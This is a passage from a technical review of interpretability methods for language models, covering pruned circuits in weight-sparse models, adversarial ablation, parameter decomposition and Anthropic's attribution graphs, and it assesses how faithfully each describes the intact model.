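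A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a later head applies a threshold to that average to detect a nested list. If this is right, a long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket. The unpruned sparse model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake. Like Wang and colleagues' prediction that repeating "Mary" would mislead GPT-2, these predictions concern the unpruned model, so they are better evidence of faithfulness than the pruned circuit's low loss. However, the researchers spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted, and for this one they also removed redundant nodes and rescaled others by hand.

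Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so they are unlikely to replace dense models. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit for a second task had a weaker effect, and Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

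They concede that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter one, causal scrubbing, which requires that any node outside the circuit can take any value it has on ordinary text without hurting performance. They defend mean ablation by arguing that putting a model into an unusual state should harm its performance much more often than help it, so the test is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. That seems reasonable for a circuit chosen at random, but the mask is trained to lower the loss, so training can find the unusual states that help.

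### What pruning can find

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) looked for such exceptions in two-layer models trained on simple English stories, using nearly the same pruning method. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one on two tasks, predicting a pronoun and a simplified version of IOI. On the third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one.

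Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values because this usually produced smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thought averages might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task.

In that task, the model completes "when rita went to the woods," with "she". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsense targets, "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which suggests that pruning responds to what the model has learned. But 30 nodes is still a very small circuit, so small size and low loss don't show that a mechanism existed before pruning.

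The circuits for the real tasks also worked differently from the intact model. In one pronoun circuit, the mask removed every node that controls where an attention head attends, so the head attended equally to all tokens. In the intact model, the same head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

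Pruning changed the roles of some nodes. One node in an IOI circuit was negative on female names after pruning, but positive on male names in the intact model. A node in another circuit distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Anyone who labelled these nodes from their activity in the pruned circuit would misdescribe the intact model.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A circuit may also fail on prompts that differ slightly from those used for pruning. In the simplified IOI task, the model completes "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so two rules give the right answer:

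- use the pronoun that matches the first name;
- use the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second name.

The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule correctly gives "him", while the second gives "her".

The intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. Drori then pruned the model 100 times, varying the initial mask and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached a loss below 0.15, but many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they had kept only the second rule.

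Pruning is supposed to reveal which rule the model uses, even when the prompts can't distinguish the two rules, as here. But a method based only on the task loss doesn't use the evidence inside the model. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so a researcher who pruned once could have reported either rule.

### The effect of layer normalisation

Layer normalisation, one of the rescaling steps that the formula in the opening section leaves out, may be part of the explanation. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a measure of the vector's size. Pruning removes most contributions to the vector and makes it smaller, so the division enlarges the contributions that remain.

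Suppose ten nodes in the intact model each contribute 0.5 in the direction that favours the right answer, and the whole vector has size 10. Normalisation divides by the vector's size, so the signal for the right answer is 5 / 10 = 0.5. If a pruned circuit keeps only one of these nodes and its vector has size 0.6, its signal is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83, which is stronger than the intact model's.

Drori tested this by freezing the scale, or dividing the circuit's vectors by the sizes measured in the intact model. The signal in the example would then be 0.5 / 10 = 0.05, and the circuit would need the other nodes too. As expected, freezing produced much larger circuits at the same loss.

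With a frozen scale, circuits from the wider of two sparse models did better on same-gender prompts, but circuits from the narrower one did worse. Drori found this surprising and warns that it may partly be luck, because all 100 runs for a given model and task shared the same tuned settings. Freezing the scale removes one way to get a low loss with too few nodes, but evidently other ways remain.

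### Sparse weights without pruning

These failures concern the pruning method and don't show that weight sparsity is useless. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied sparse models without extracting circuits. They set one MLP weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short rules describing those places.

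To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. Suppose that removing the weight completely raises the loss by 0.0010, and that restoring it only where the rule applies reverses 0.0008 of this increase. The rule then recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply should recover little, say 20%. The score is the smaller of the first fraction and one minus the second. In this example both are 0.8, so the score is 0.8, and the pass mark was 0.75. A rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text.

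They then checked the rules on ten new samples of text. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from a model made by Gao and colleagues passed reliably. In a sparse model trained on simple stories, 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia-70M.

This test changes one weight and leaves the rest of the model intact, so no search over combinations of removed parts can inflate the result. The result supports the view that sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret. But the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does, and most nonzero weights did not pass the test.

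### Removing important nodes that cancel

A commenter on Drori's post who works on splitting up model weights offers a more general explanation for the misleading circuits. They argue that in a very large graph, a search can get almost any result from a few nodes by removing important nodes whose effects cancel.

In a hypothetical model, three nodes determine the logit difference. K adds 2, P adds 3 and Q subtracts 3, so the total is 2. Pruning keeps K and removes P and Q.

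| Removed | Logit difference | What the circuit {K} predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| P and Q | 2 | 2 |
| P only | −1 | 2 |
| Q only | 5 | 2 |
| Half of P | 0.5 | 2 |

The usual test uses only the second row, where the circuit matches the model perfectly. The circuit also passes the other tests from the opening section. It is complete because removing K gives 0 in both the circuit and the full model, and it is minimal because removing K changes the output. But P and Q are each more influential than K, and removing P alone makes the model output the wrong answer.

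With thousands of nodes, the mask does not need to find exact pairs. It only has to remove a set of nodes whose combined effect lowers the task loss, and gradients guide the search towards such sets. If the target is nonsense, the search can remove the nodes that suppress the nonsense answer. Section 5 described a similar problem, where a score could rank a damaged circuit above the true one, but here the pruning directly optimises the score. Drori expects attribution graphs to be less vulnerable because their pruning does not optimise directly for task loss.

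### Ablating whatever does the most damage

If all the components outside a circuit are irrelevant, removing any subset of those components should make little difference. Researchers can't test every subset, but they can sample subsets at random (stochastic ablation) or use an optimiser to find the one whose removal does the most damage (adversarial ablation). In the example, adversarial ablation would remove P and leave Q, and the circuit {K} would fail. A circuit would have to include P and Q to pass.

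Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built a method around this idea. They work with the model's weights instead of its activations, and split each weight matrix W into a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term, called a subcomponent, measures how far its input points in one direction (v) and writes the result along another (u). One such decomposition, trained for an ordinary dense model with four layers and 67 million parameters, had about 10,000 subcomponents in use. A single token position needed 205 of them on average.

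A second network predicts how important each subcomponent is at each position, as a number g from 0 to 1. During training, a mask multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is also between 0 and 1. If g is 1, m is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1, so the subcomponent may be removed, kept or reduced. Throughout training, they use both random values of r and values that an optimiser chooses to push the output as far as possible from the original, measured by KL divergence. The decomposition and the predicted importances must keep this divergence small while using as few subcomponents as they can.

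Bushnaq and colleagues give another reason for demanding this much. A decomposition could have a separate component for every text in the training data, each built to reproduce the model's output on that text. This lookup table would reveal nothing about the model, but it would score perfectly on a test that keeps the right component and removes all the others together. It would fail a test that can leave some of the other components in, because they would interfere.

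### The same prediction with and without an adversary

For a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues draw an attribution graph whose nodes are subcomponents at particular token positions. The weight of the edge from a source to a target is

(slope of the target's activation with respect to the source's) × (source's activation) × (source's importance).

They block the gradient through all other subcomponents, so the edge measures only direct influence.

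They choose the nodes by adjusting the importances again for one prompt, this time to preserve only the probability of one chosen token. They do this in two ways. One produces an adversarially pruned graph, which has to preserve that probability under random and adversarial masks. The other uses the importances themselves as the masks, so it removes everything outside the graph at once, much as Gao and colleagues do.

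The first example is "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost".

| | Pruned with an adversary | Pruned without one |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents | 150 | 6 |
| Probability of "her", everything else removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Probability of "her", random masks | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Probability of "her", adversarial masks | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

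The six subcomponents form two clear routes. One carries gender information from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer. The other starts from the verb "lost" and promotes a pronoun. Both closely match the two strongest routes in the larger graph, and in that sense are real. Removing the last subcomponent of the gender route from the full model also changes its top prediction to "his". The small graph also works for "The lady lost her crown".

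But the six subcomponents leave out most of what keeps the prediction stable. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that they promote "her" without suppressing the parts of the model that favour other words. A graph pruned with random masks alone had 14 subcomponents and also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks, so random sampling was not enough here.

When isolated, the larger graph gives "her" a probability of 1.000, far above the model's 0.586, probably because the pruning rewards a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the model. Its better score under adversarial masks is unsurprising, since it was pruned against the same kind of adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that all 150 subcomponents probably play some role, but some may be there only to withstand unusual combinations of ablations that never occur when the model runs normally.

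The second example provides a more independent check. On the text "< u , v >", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". The adversarially pruned graph has 158 subcomponents, including several in the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0). Removing these from the full model reduces the probability to 0.015, so they clearly matter. Removing them from the graph has very different effects depending on the mask:

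| Where the layer 1 attention outputs are removed | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.015 |
| Graph, adversarial masks | 0.021 |
| Graph, everything outside it removed | about 1.000 |

The last two rows test mechanistic faithfulness on an internal part of the model, using the same nodes and the same intervention. The ordinary way of isolating a circuit, removing everything else, fails badly because the graph then wrongly predicts that this attention layer is unnecessary. With adversarial masks, the graph's prediction is close to what happens in the full model.

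Pruning without the adversary reduces the bracket graph to 14 subcomponents. This smaller graph still predicts the bracket when isolated but fails completely under adversarial masks. Bushnaq and colleagues trace its main route from the opening bracket to attention in layer 2, bypassing the layer 1 attention that the full model needs.

### Limiting the adversary

An unrestricted adversary would reject good explanations too. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents are irrelevant to a prompt, but each adds a little noise to the logit difference, half of them 0.01 and half −0.01, so the noise adds up to zero. An adversary that removes only the negative half raises the logit difference by 5.

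Bushnaq and colleagues want the adversary to find faults that affect many inputs rather than exploit noise in a single input, so when they evaluate the decomposition, the adversary must use the same choices for every text in a batch. During training, they reuse and update one set of choices from batch to batch, which takes less computation. A graph for one prompt has no batch to share choices across, so the adversary can control only subcomponents that the decomposition had already marked as important somewhere in the prompt. The rest get random masks.

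The decomposition's KL divergence from the original model also rises with the number of adversarial optimisation steps, from 0.83 at 20 steps to 3.8 at 80 and 40.2 at 320. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better method could withstand more steps, but they don't know how much robustness a faithful explanation needs. They suggest requiring enough to cover the ablations that people would realistically perform. That is sensible for model editing, but it doesn't provide a cut-off for deciding whether a graph is faithful.

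### Remaining costs

Adversarial pruning produces larger circuits, which lack much of the simplicity that made small circuits attractive. The pronoun graph grew from 6 subcomponents to 150, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all of them. Nobody has yet shown whether circuits in weight-sparse models would remain much smaller than those in dense models under the same test. Drori proposes checking this with a pruning method designed for faithfulness.

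The decomposition also performs worse than the original model. With random masks, its loss on new text was 2.84, compared with 2.71 for the original. The original had reached 2.84 after about 27% of its training computation. The network that predicts importance has eight layers and is wider than the four-layer model it analyses, so applying the method to a large model could take a lot of computation.

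The edges are still gradient estimates, so they have the weaknesses described in section 4. The graph also can't compute the output by itself, because it records how strongly one node influenced another on this prompt but not the function that connects them.

The adversary also does not ensure a unique decomposition. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, the subcomponents' reading and writing directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with their closest matches in other runs, compared with 0.13 before training. They suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

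## Anthropic's feature attribution graphs and their perturbation tests

Bushnaq and colleagues built their graphs by splitting up a model's weights. Most feature attribution graphs instead use a second network to split the model's activations into learned features. This network never reproduces the model perfectly, so the graph also needs nodes for whatever the network missed.

### Sparse feature circuits

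The forerunner of Anthropic's graphs is the work of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is, which is zero for most features on any given input. The term b is the same for every input, and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Because ε makes the equation exact, treating the features and errors as parts of the model does not change its output. Marks and colleagues used both as nodes, estimated their patching effects from gradients, and kept the nodes and edges above a threshold.

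Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with prompts such as "The girls that the teacher sees", which requires the verb "have". They mean-ablated every node outside the circuit and used the normalised faithfulness score, which sets the fully ablated model at zero. About 100 nodes recovered most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 recovered most of Gemma's. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to recover half. The comparison is uneven because the feature circuits include error nodes, each of which is an entire vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. When the residual stream's error nodes were removed, the highest score the circuits could reach fell severely.

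The circuits they interpreted were much less faithful than these. To keep the labelling manageable, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, and both circuits scored 0.21. Some of their features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others mark the end of the clause and help carry that information to the verb. This may correctly describe part of the mechanism, since removing only a few circuit nodes from the full model destroyed its performance, but it can't be the whole explanation because the circuits recover only a fifth of the behaviour. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports smaller circuits that recover more of the logit difference, found by training a mask over the features. However, Section 7 showed that this method can also find circuits the intact model doesn't use.

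The best evidence for the features comes from an experiment that edited a classifier. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), the preprint of the same paper, describes it in detail. The researchers trained the classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could use either gender or profession to tell them apart. Its circuit had 67 features. The researchers inspected these and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, which almost eliminated the classifier's dependence on gender. This worked as well as choosing 55 features with the help of gender labels. The result supports the feature labels and the choice of nodes, but it doesn't test the edges. The preprint also concedes that much of its evaluation is qualitative.

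### Replacing the MLPs

An autoencoder describes activations at a single point. A feature's influence on a feature several layers later still passes through MLPs, and the effect of an MLP depends on everything else in its input. A transcoder avoids this by predicting the MLP's output from its input, using sparse features in between.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their graphs on transcoders. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They studied a small research model with 18 layers and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) computes the features of layer ℓ from the residual stream x at that layer and predicts the MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

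a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = the sum, over layers k = 1 to ℓ, of D(k→ℓ) a(k)

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the matrices W and D to bring each ŷ close to the real MLP output while keeping few features active. A per-layer transcoder is simpler because its features contribute only to the MLP output of their own layer.

The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Haiku the figures were 30 million features, 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

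The replacement model substitutes the CLT's predictions for the outputs of every MLP. Its errors are not corrected, so small errors in early layers alter the input to later ones and can build up. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often its most likely next token matched that of the original research model. They used only prompts that the original model completes correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest tokens. With the largest CLT, the two models agreed on 50% of these prompts. This is a demanding test of behavioural faithfulness because errors can accumulate, but it evaluates the whole CLT rather than any particular graph.

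### Why the match on one prompt is guaranteed

A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time would be a poor basis for explaining a particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's real output and the CLT's prediction, and add that difference back as a constant, called an error node. They also fix the attention patterns and the layer normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run.

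The local model's output then matches the original's exactly, regardless of the CLT's accuracy. In this invented example, the real MLP computes x², the input on the prompt is 3, and three transcoders approximate the MLP.

| | Output at x = 3 | Error node | Total at x = 3 | Total at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MLP: x² | 9 | – | 9 | 16 |
| Transcoder A: 6x − 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 15 |
| Transcoder B: 2x | 6 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
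| Transcoder C: always 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

All three totals match exactly on the original prompt, even that of transcoder C, which has learned nothing, so the match is no evidence that the two models share a mechanism. The totals differ only when the input changes, because the error node stays at its old value. A small error node isn't enough to show a shared mechanism either. A transcoder that computes 3x would have zero error at x = 3, but its total at x = 4 would be 12. Testing for a shared mechanism requires perturbing both models and comparing the results.

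### Edges and influence

Freezing attention and normalisation makes every direct route between two features linear. The weight of the edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is how much one unit of it adds to the target's input, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The input to a feature, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges.

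Suppose a "say Austin" feature has three incoming edges. A "Texas" feature with activation 4 and w = 0.5 contributes 2, another feature contributes −0.5, and an error node contributes 1. The total is 2.5, and the graph accounts for it exactly. However, the error node has no label and no incoming edges, so the graph can't trace its contribution of 1 any further back.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To choose which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target, which turns the three edges above into 0.57, 0.14 and 0.29. They then compute each node's influence score by adding up all its paths to the output with the same formula as CAGE, weighting each output token by its probability.

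Taking absolute values keeps negative edges, which CAGE discards, but loses their sign. A feature that strongly suppresses the answer can have the same influence as one that promotes it. If the only two edges into a node are 5 and −5, they cancel in the model, but each receives half of the influence. A high influence score therefore indicates that a node takes part in the computation, but it doesn't show whether removing the node would make the answer more or less likely.

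Pruning keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

### What pruning costs

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's immediate inputs that does not come from error nodes, averaged with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output.

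Suppose the output gets all its input from one feature, and that feature gets 60% of its input from a token and 40% from an error node. The replacement score is 0.6 because it counts only paths that lead all the way back to the prompt. The completeness score is 0.8, the average of the output's inputs, which are fully explained, and the feature's, which are 60% explained, since both nodes carry equal weight here. Completeness is higher because it also counts the explained last step of paths that start at an error node. One real graph, for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" and the answer "telephone", had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, the same prompt had a completeness of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37.

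After pruning, the removed features count as errors too. These are the results for one prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Influence the kept nodes must cover | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

So at the default setting, 30% of the weighted input to the nodes comes from errors or from features that the reader never sees.

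Both scores are calculated from the graph, without intervening on the original model. They can also move in the opposite direction from behavioural faithfulness. In a joint report by several research organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe training GPT-2 transcoders further to make the replacement model's output match the original model's. The KL divergence improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

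The diagrams most readers see are simpler still. Ameisen and colleagues group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand, label each group and draw only the groups they consider noteworthy. They chose not to measure whether these diagrams are sufficient to produce the behaviour, because the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. That is reasonable for a summary, but it means nobody can give these diagrams a score like the IOI circuit's 87%.

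### Perturbing the original model

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. A CLT feature contributes to many layers, and adding its contribution at each one in turn might count the same effect twice, since a later layer may already be responding to the change in an earlier one. They instead use "constrained patching", in which they compute the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold the MLPs at those values, and let the model run normally after the last layer in the range, keeping attention frozen throughout.

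With this design, some predictions are almost certain to hold. Suppose a graph has a path from feature A through B and C to the output. The edge from A to B is a fixed linear effect, so if B lies within the patched range, suppressing A must reduce B's input by the amount on the edge, whatever the model does elsewhere. The effects on C and the output are informative because they depend on how the original model responds to the change in B.

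On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured the KL divergence between the altered and normal outputs. A feature's influence in the graph predicted this effect better than its direct edge to the output did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation did. The graph's indirect paths therefore contain information about a feature's effect on the output.

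They also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the change in the second when they removed the first. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72, so the graph is fairly good at identifying which features affect each other most. However, the test ignores the direction of the effects, and a ranking can be right even when the sizes are wrong. The patched range also extended two layers beyond each removed feature, so some of the agreement probably comes from direct edges, where the test was almost certain to succeed.

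Anthropic's broadest test evaluates the local replacement model as a whole. It applies the same perturbation to this model and the original, then compares the resulting changes in each later layer. One layer after the intervention, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The paper's appendix gives a range of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for the similarity. For a single perturbation, a similarity of 0.8 leaves at least 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the squared change unexplained, even if the predicted change has the ideal length.

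The agreement gets much worse over later layers. The direction of the predicted change drifts gradually, while its size can become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation factors cause this, since in the original model these factors adjust when activations grow. Although larger CLTs reconstruct activations more accurately, they were slightly less faithful in direction and worse in size.

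These results contrast with the paper's case studies, where perturbations usually had the expected effects. But the case studies are an easier test, because the researchers typically perturb a whole supernode, check only the direction of the effect, and try several layer ranges before reporting the one with the largest effect. They also commonly set features to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero often changes too little. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing features for the final digit 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit. This result is consistent with the graph's separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum, but it doesn't show why the new digit should be 8.

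### From Dallas to Sacramento

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It could work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both routes. In the longer one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and the two branches together activate "say Austin".

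Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before running any interventions. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but hardly changed "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku give answers that weren't capitals.

They then replaced the intermediate step. The same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" activates features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though places that aren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

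This is good evidence for the two-step route. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a fixed association between Dallas and Austin can't explain the new answer. The experiment also tested a prediction about the original model's output. Lindsey and colleagues regard this as the most important kind of check because constrained patching can't guarantee the result. The inhibition results make it less likely that the whole explanation is the "California" features promoting "Sacramento" directly, without using the request for a capital, because suppressing "say a capital" changed the kind of answer.

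The swap leaves several parts of the graph untested. It doesn't show how much the two-step route and the direct association each contribute to the normal answer, because a strong enough push towards California could overpower both. It moves whole groups of features, so individual edges within or between the groups could be wrong. It also doesn't test the sizes of the edges. To test those, one could suppress "Texas" by several amounts and compare each drop in the logit for "Austin" with the graph's prediction.

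It is also a selected example. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful studies capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Error nodes account for some of the failures. When Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also show only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that switch off for familiar names, so an ordinary graph for a well-known name omits them, even though their inactivity is part of the reason Haiku answers.

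### Explaining where the model attends

The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular tokens, because they keep attention frozen. For example, Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which is accurate but unhelpful because it doesn't show why the model attended to that word and not another. Similarly, in multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options without showing how the model identified option B as correct. The perturbation tests can't expose this gap because they keep attention frozen too.

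Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. A head decides how strongly to attend from one position to another by computing a score from the vectors at the two positions:

score = qᵀ M k

Here q is the vector at the position doing the attending, k is the vector at the position it may attend to, and M is a matrix made from the head's weights. If q is the sum of features q₁ and q₂, and k is the sum of k₁ and k₂, the score splits into four terms:

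q₁ᵀMk₁ + q₁ᵀMk₂ + q₂ᵀMk₁ + q₂ᵀMk₂

Each term belongs to a pair of features, so the largest terms show which pairs contributed most to the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge, which connects these explanations to the graph.

For the Sally prompt, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the input that 3–10% of the heads use to compute their attention. With strong enough suppression, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested typical names for aunts instead. When the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads. This suggests that other heads normally compensate, as the backup heads do in the IOI circuit,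 and that tests with frozen attention miss this compensation.

Kamath and colleagues also studied how Haiku answers whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They found that some attention heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and others do so when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads' attention moved their attention as predicted and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence for the plausible alternative that Haiku first works out the banana's colour and then compares it with "yellow".

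The method still has gaps. It explains each attention score separately, although a head's attention depends on how scores at different positions compete. For the multiple-choice question, the researchers traced the answer to features that mark the correct option, but error nodes hid much of how the model computed those features. The researchers also replaced the transcoders with autoencoders at every layer to keep track of individual heads. This makes the steps through MLPs nonlinear, so an edge may hold only for very small changes on that one prompt.

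### Replications and tests of planning

Several groups have rebuilt the method for open models, including Gemma-2-2B, Llama and Qwen3-4B. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors report that the graphs are generally sensible and reproduce many of the original findings, though some parts are uninterpretable. They also point out that each graph describes a single run, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but does not directly show the general algorithm it uses for addition.

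Other research has found that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but transcoder graphs of addition show something more like a lookup table, with features for particular combinations of digits. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors suggest that transcoders "shatter" geometric structure because they are trained to preserve information but not the relations between representations. Both accounts of addition may be accurate, like the NAND and NOR readings in section 6, but someone who saw only the lookup table would miss the structure that makes the model's method general.

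Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used attribution graphs to test whether Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters plan words ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because the word after it is "accountant". The graphs contain "accountant" features that are active before the model writes the article. If these features represent a plan, changing them should affect whether the model writes "an".

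Hanna and Ameisen found the planning features with a fixed rule based on the words each feature promotes and the texts that activate it. Setting them to zero made models less likely to choose "an" where they had chosen it correctly. Multiplying them by five greatly improved performance on cases where the models had failed. Multiplying random features did not help. The effect on cases that need "a" was almost zero, perhaps because the models choose "a" by default.

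Hanna and Ameisen then checked whether an "accountant" feature promotes "an" through later "say an" features, as the graph indicates, or directly. When they froze all the other features so that only the direct effect remained, the interventions became much weaker, and amplifying the planning features hurt as often as it helped. This tests the knock-on effect that constrained patching can't guarantee, so it is more informative about the graph than a change in the output alone.

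Hanna and Ameisen's results for poetry were less clear. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude Haiku can choose a rhyme such as "rabbit" before starting a line, and then write the line to fit it. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the original rhyme features in Qwen-3 and amplified those for another rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% accuracy when rhyming normally. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not suit it any better than the original words had, so there was little sign that the models planned the rest of the line around it.

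### Single features in an image generator

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method to FLUX.1 schnell, a model that turns noise into an image in four steps, guided by a text prompt. The model processes text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains the input to one chosen feature at one step, not the whole image. For features in the image stream, 46% of that input came from labelled features in the pruned graph and 30% from error nodes. For features in the text stream, 84% came from labelled features.

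Mazur and colleagues intervene by scaling a feature at every position and usually at every step. Annotators judged many of the resulting images without knowing which were altered. One experiment started from a feature in layer 12 that responds to reflections. In its graph, the largest source by far was a similar feature in layer 11, which suggested that the earlier feature might represent reflections more purely. They suppressed each feature separately in 85 images, multiplying its activation by −30.

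| Feature suppressed | Reflection removed or weakened | Water or mirror surface intact in those images |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | 44 of 85 | 38 of 44 |
| Layer 12 | 48 of 85 | 18 of 48 |

Suppressing two other layer 11 features, which had about 1% of the main source's attribution, left all 85 images unchanged. The graph therefore correctly showed which of the three features mattered, and the researchers used it to find a more precise way to edit reflections. But a factor of −30 is far outside the feature's normal range, so the test can't confirm the size of the edge between the main source and its target.

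In another graph, a text feature active on the word "dog" suppressed cat features. Reversing this feature on dog prompts produced no cats in 36 images, and suppressing only the dog features produced one. Doing both at lower strengths produced a cat in 36.1% of images. A search for single influential features would probably have missed the suppressor, since reversing it alone had no visible effect.

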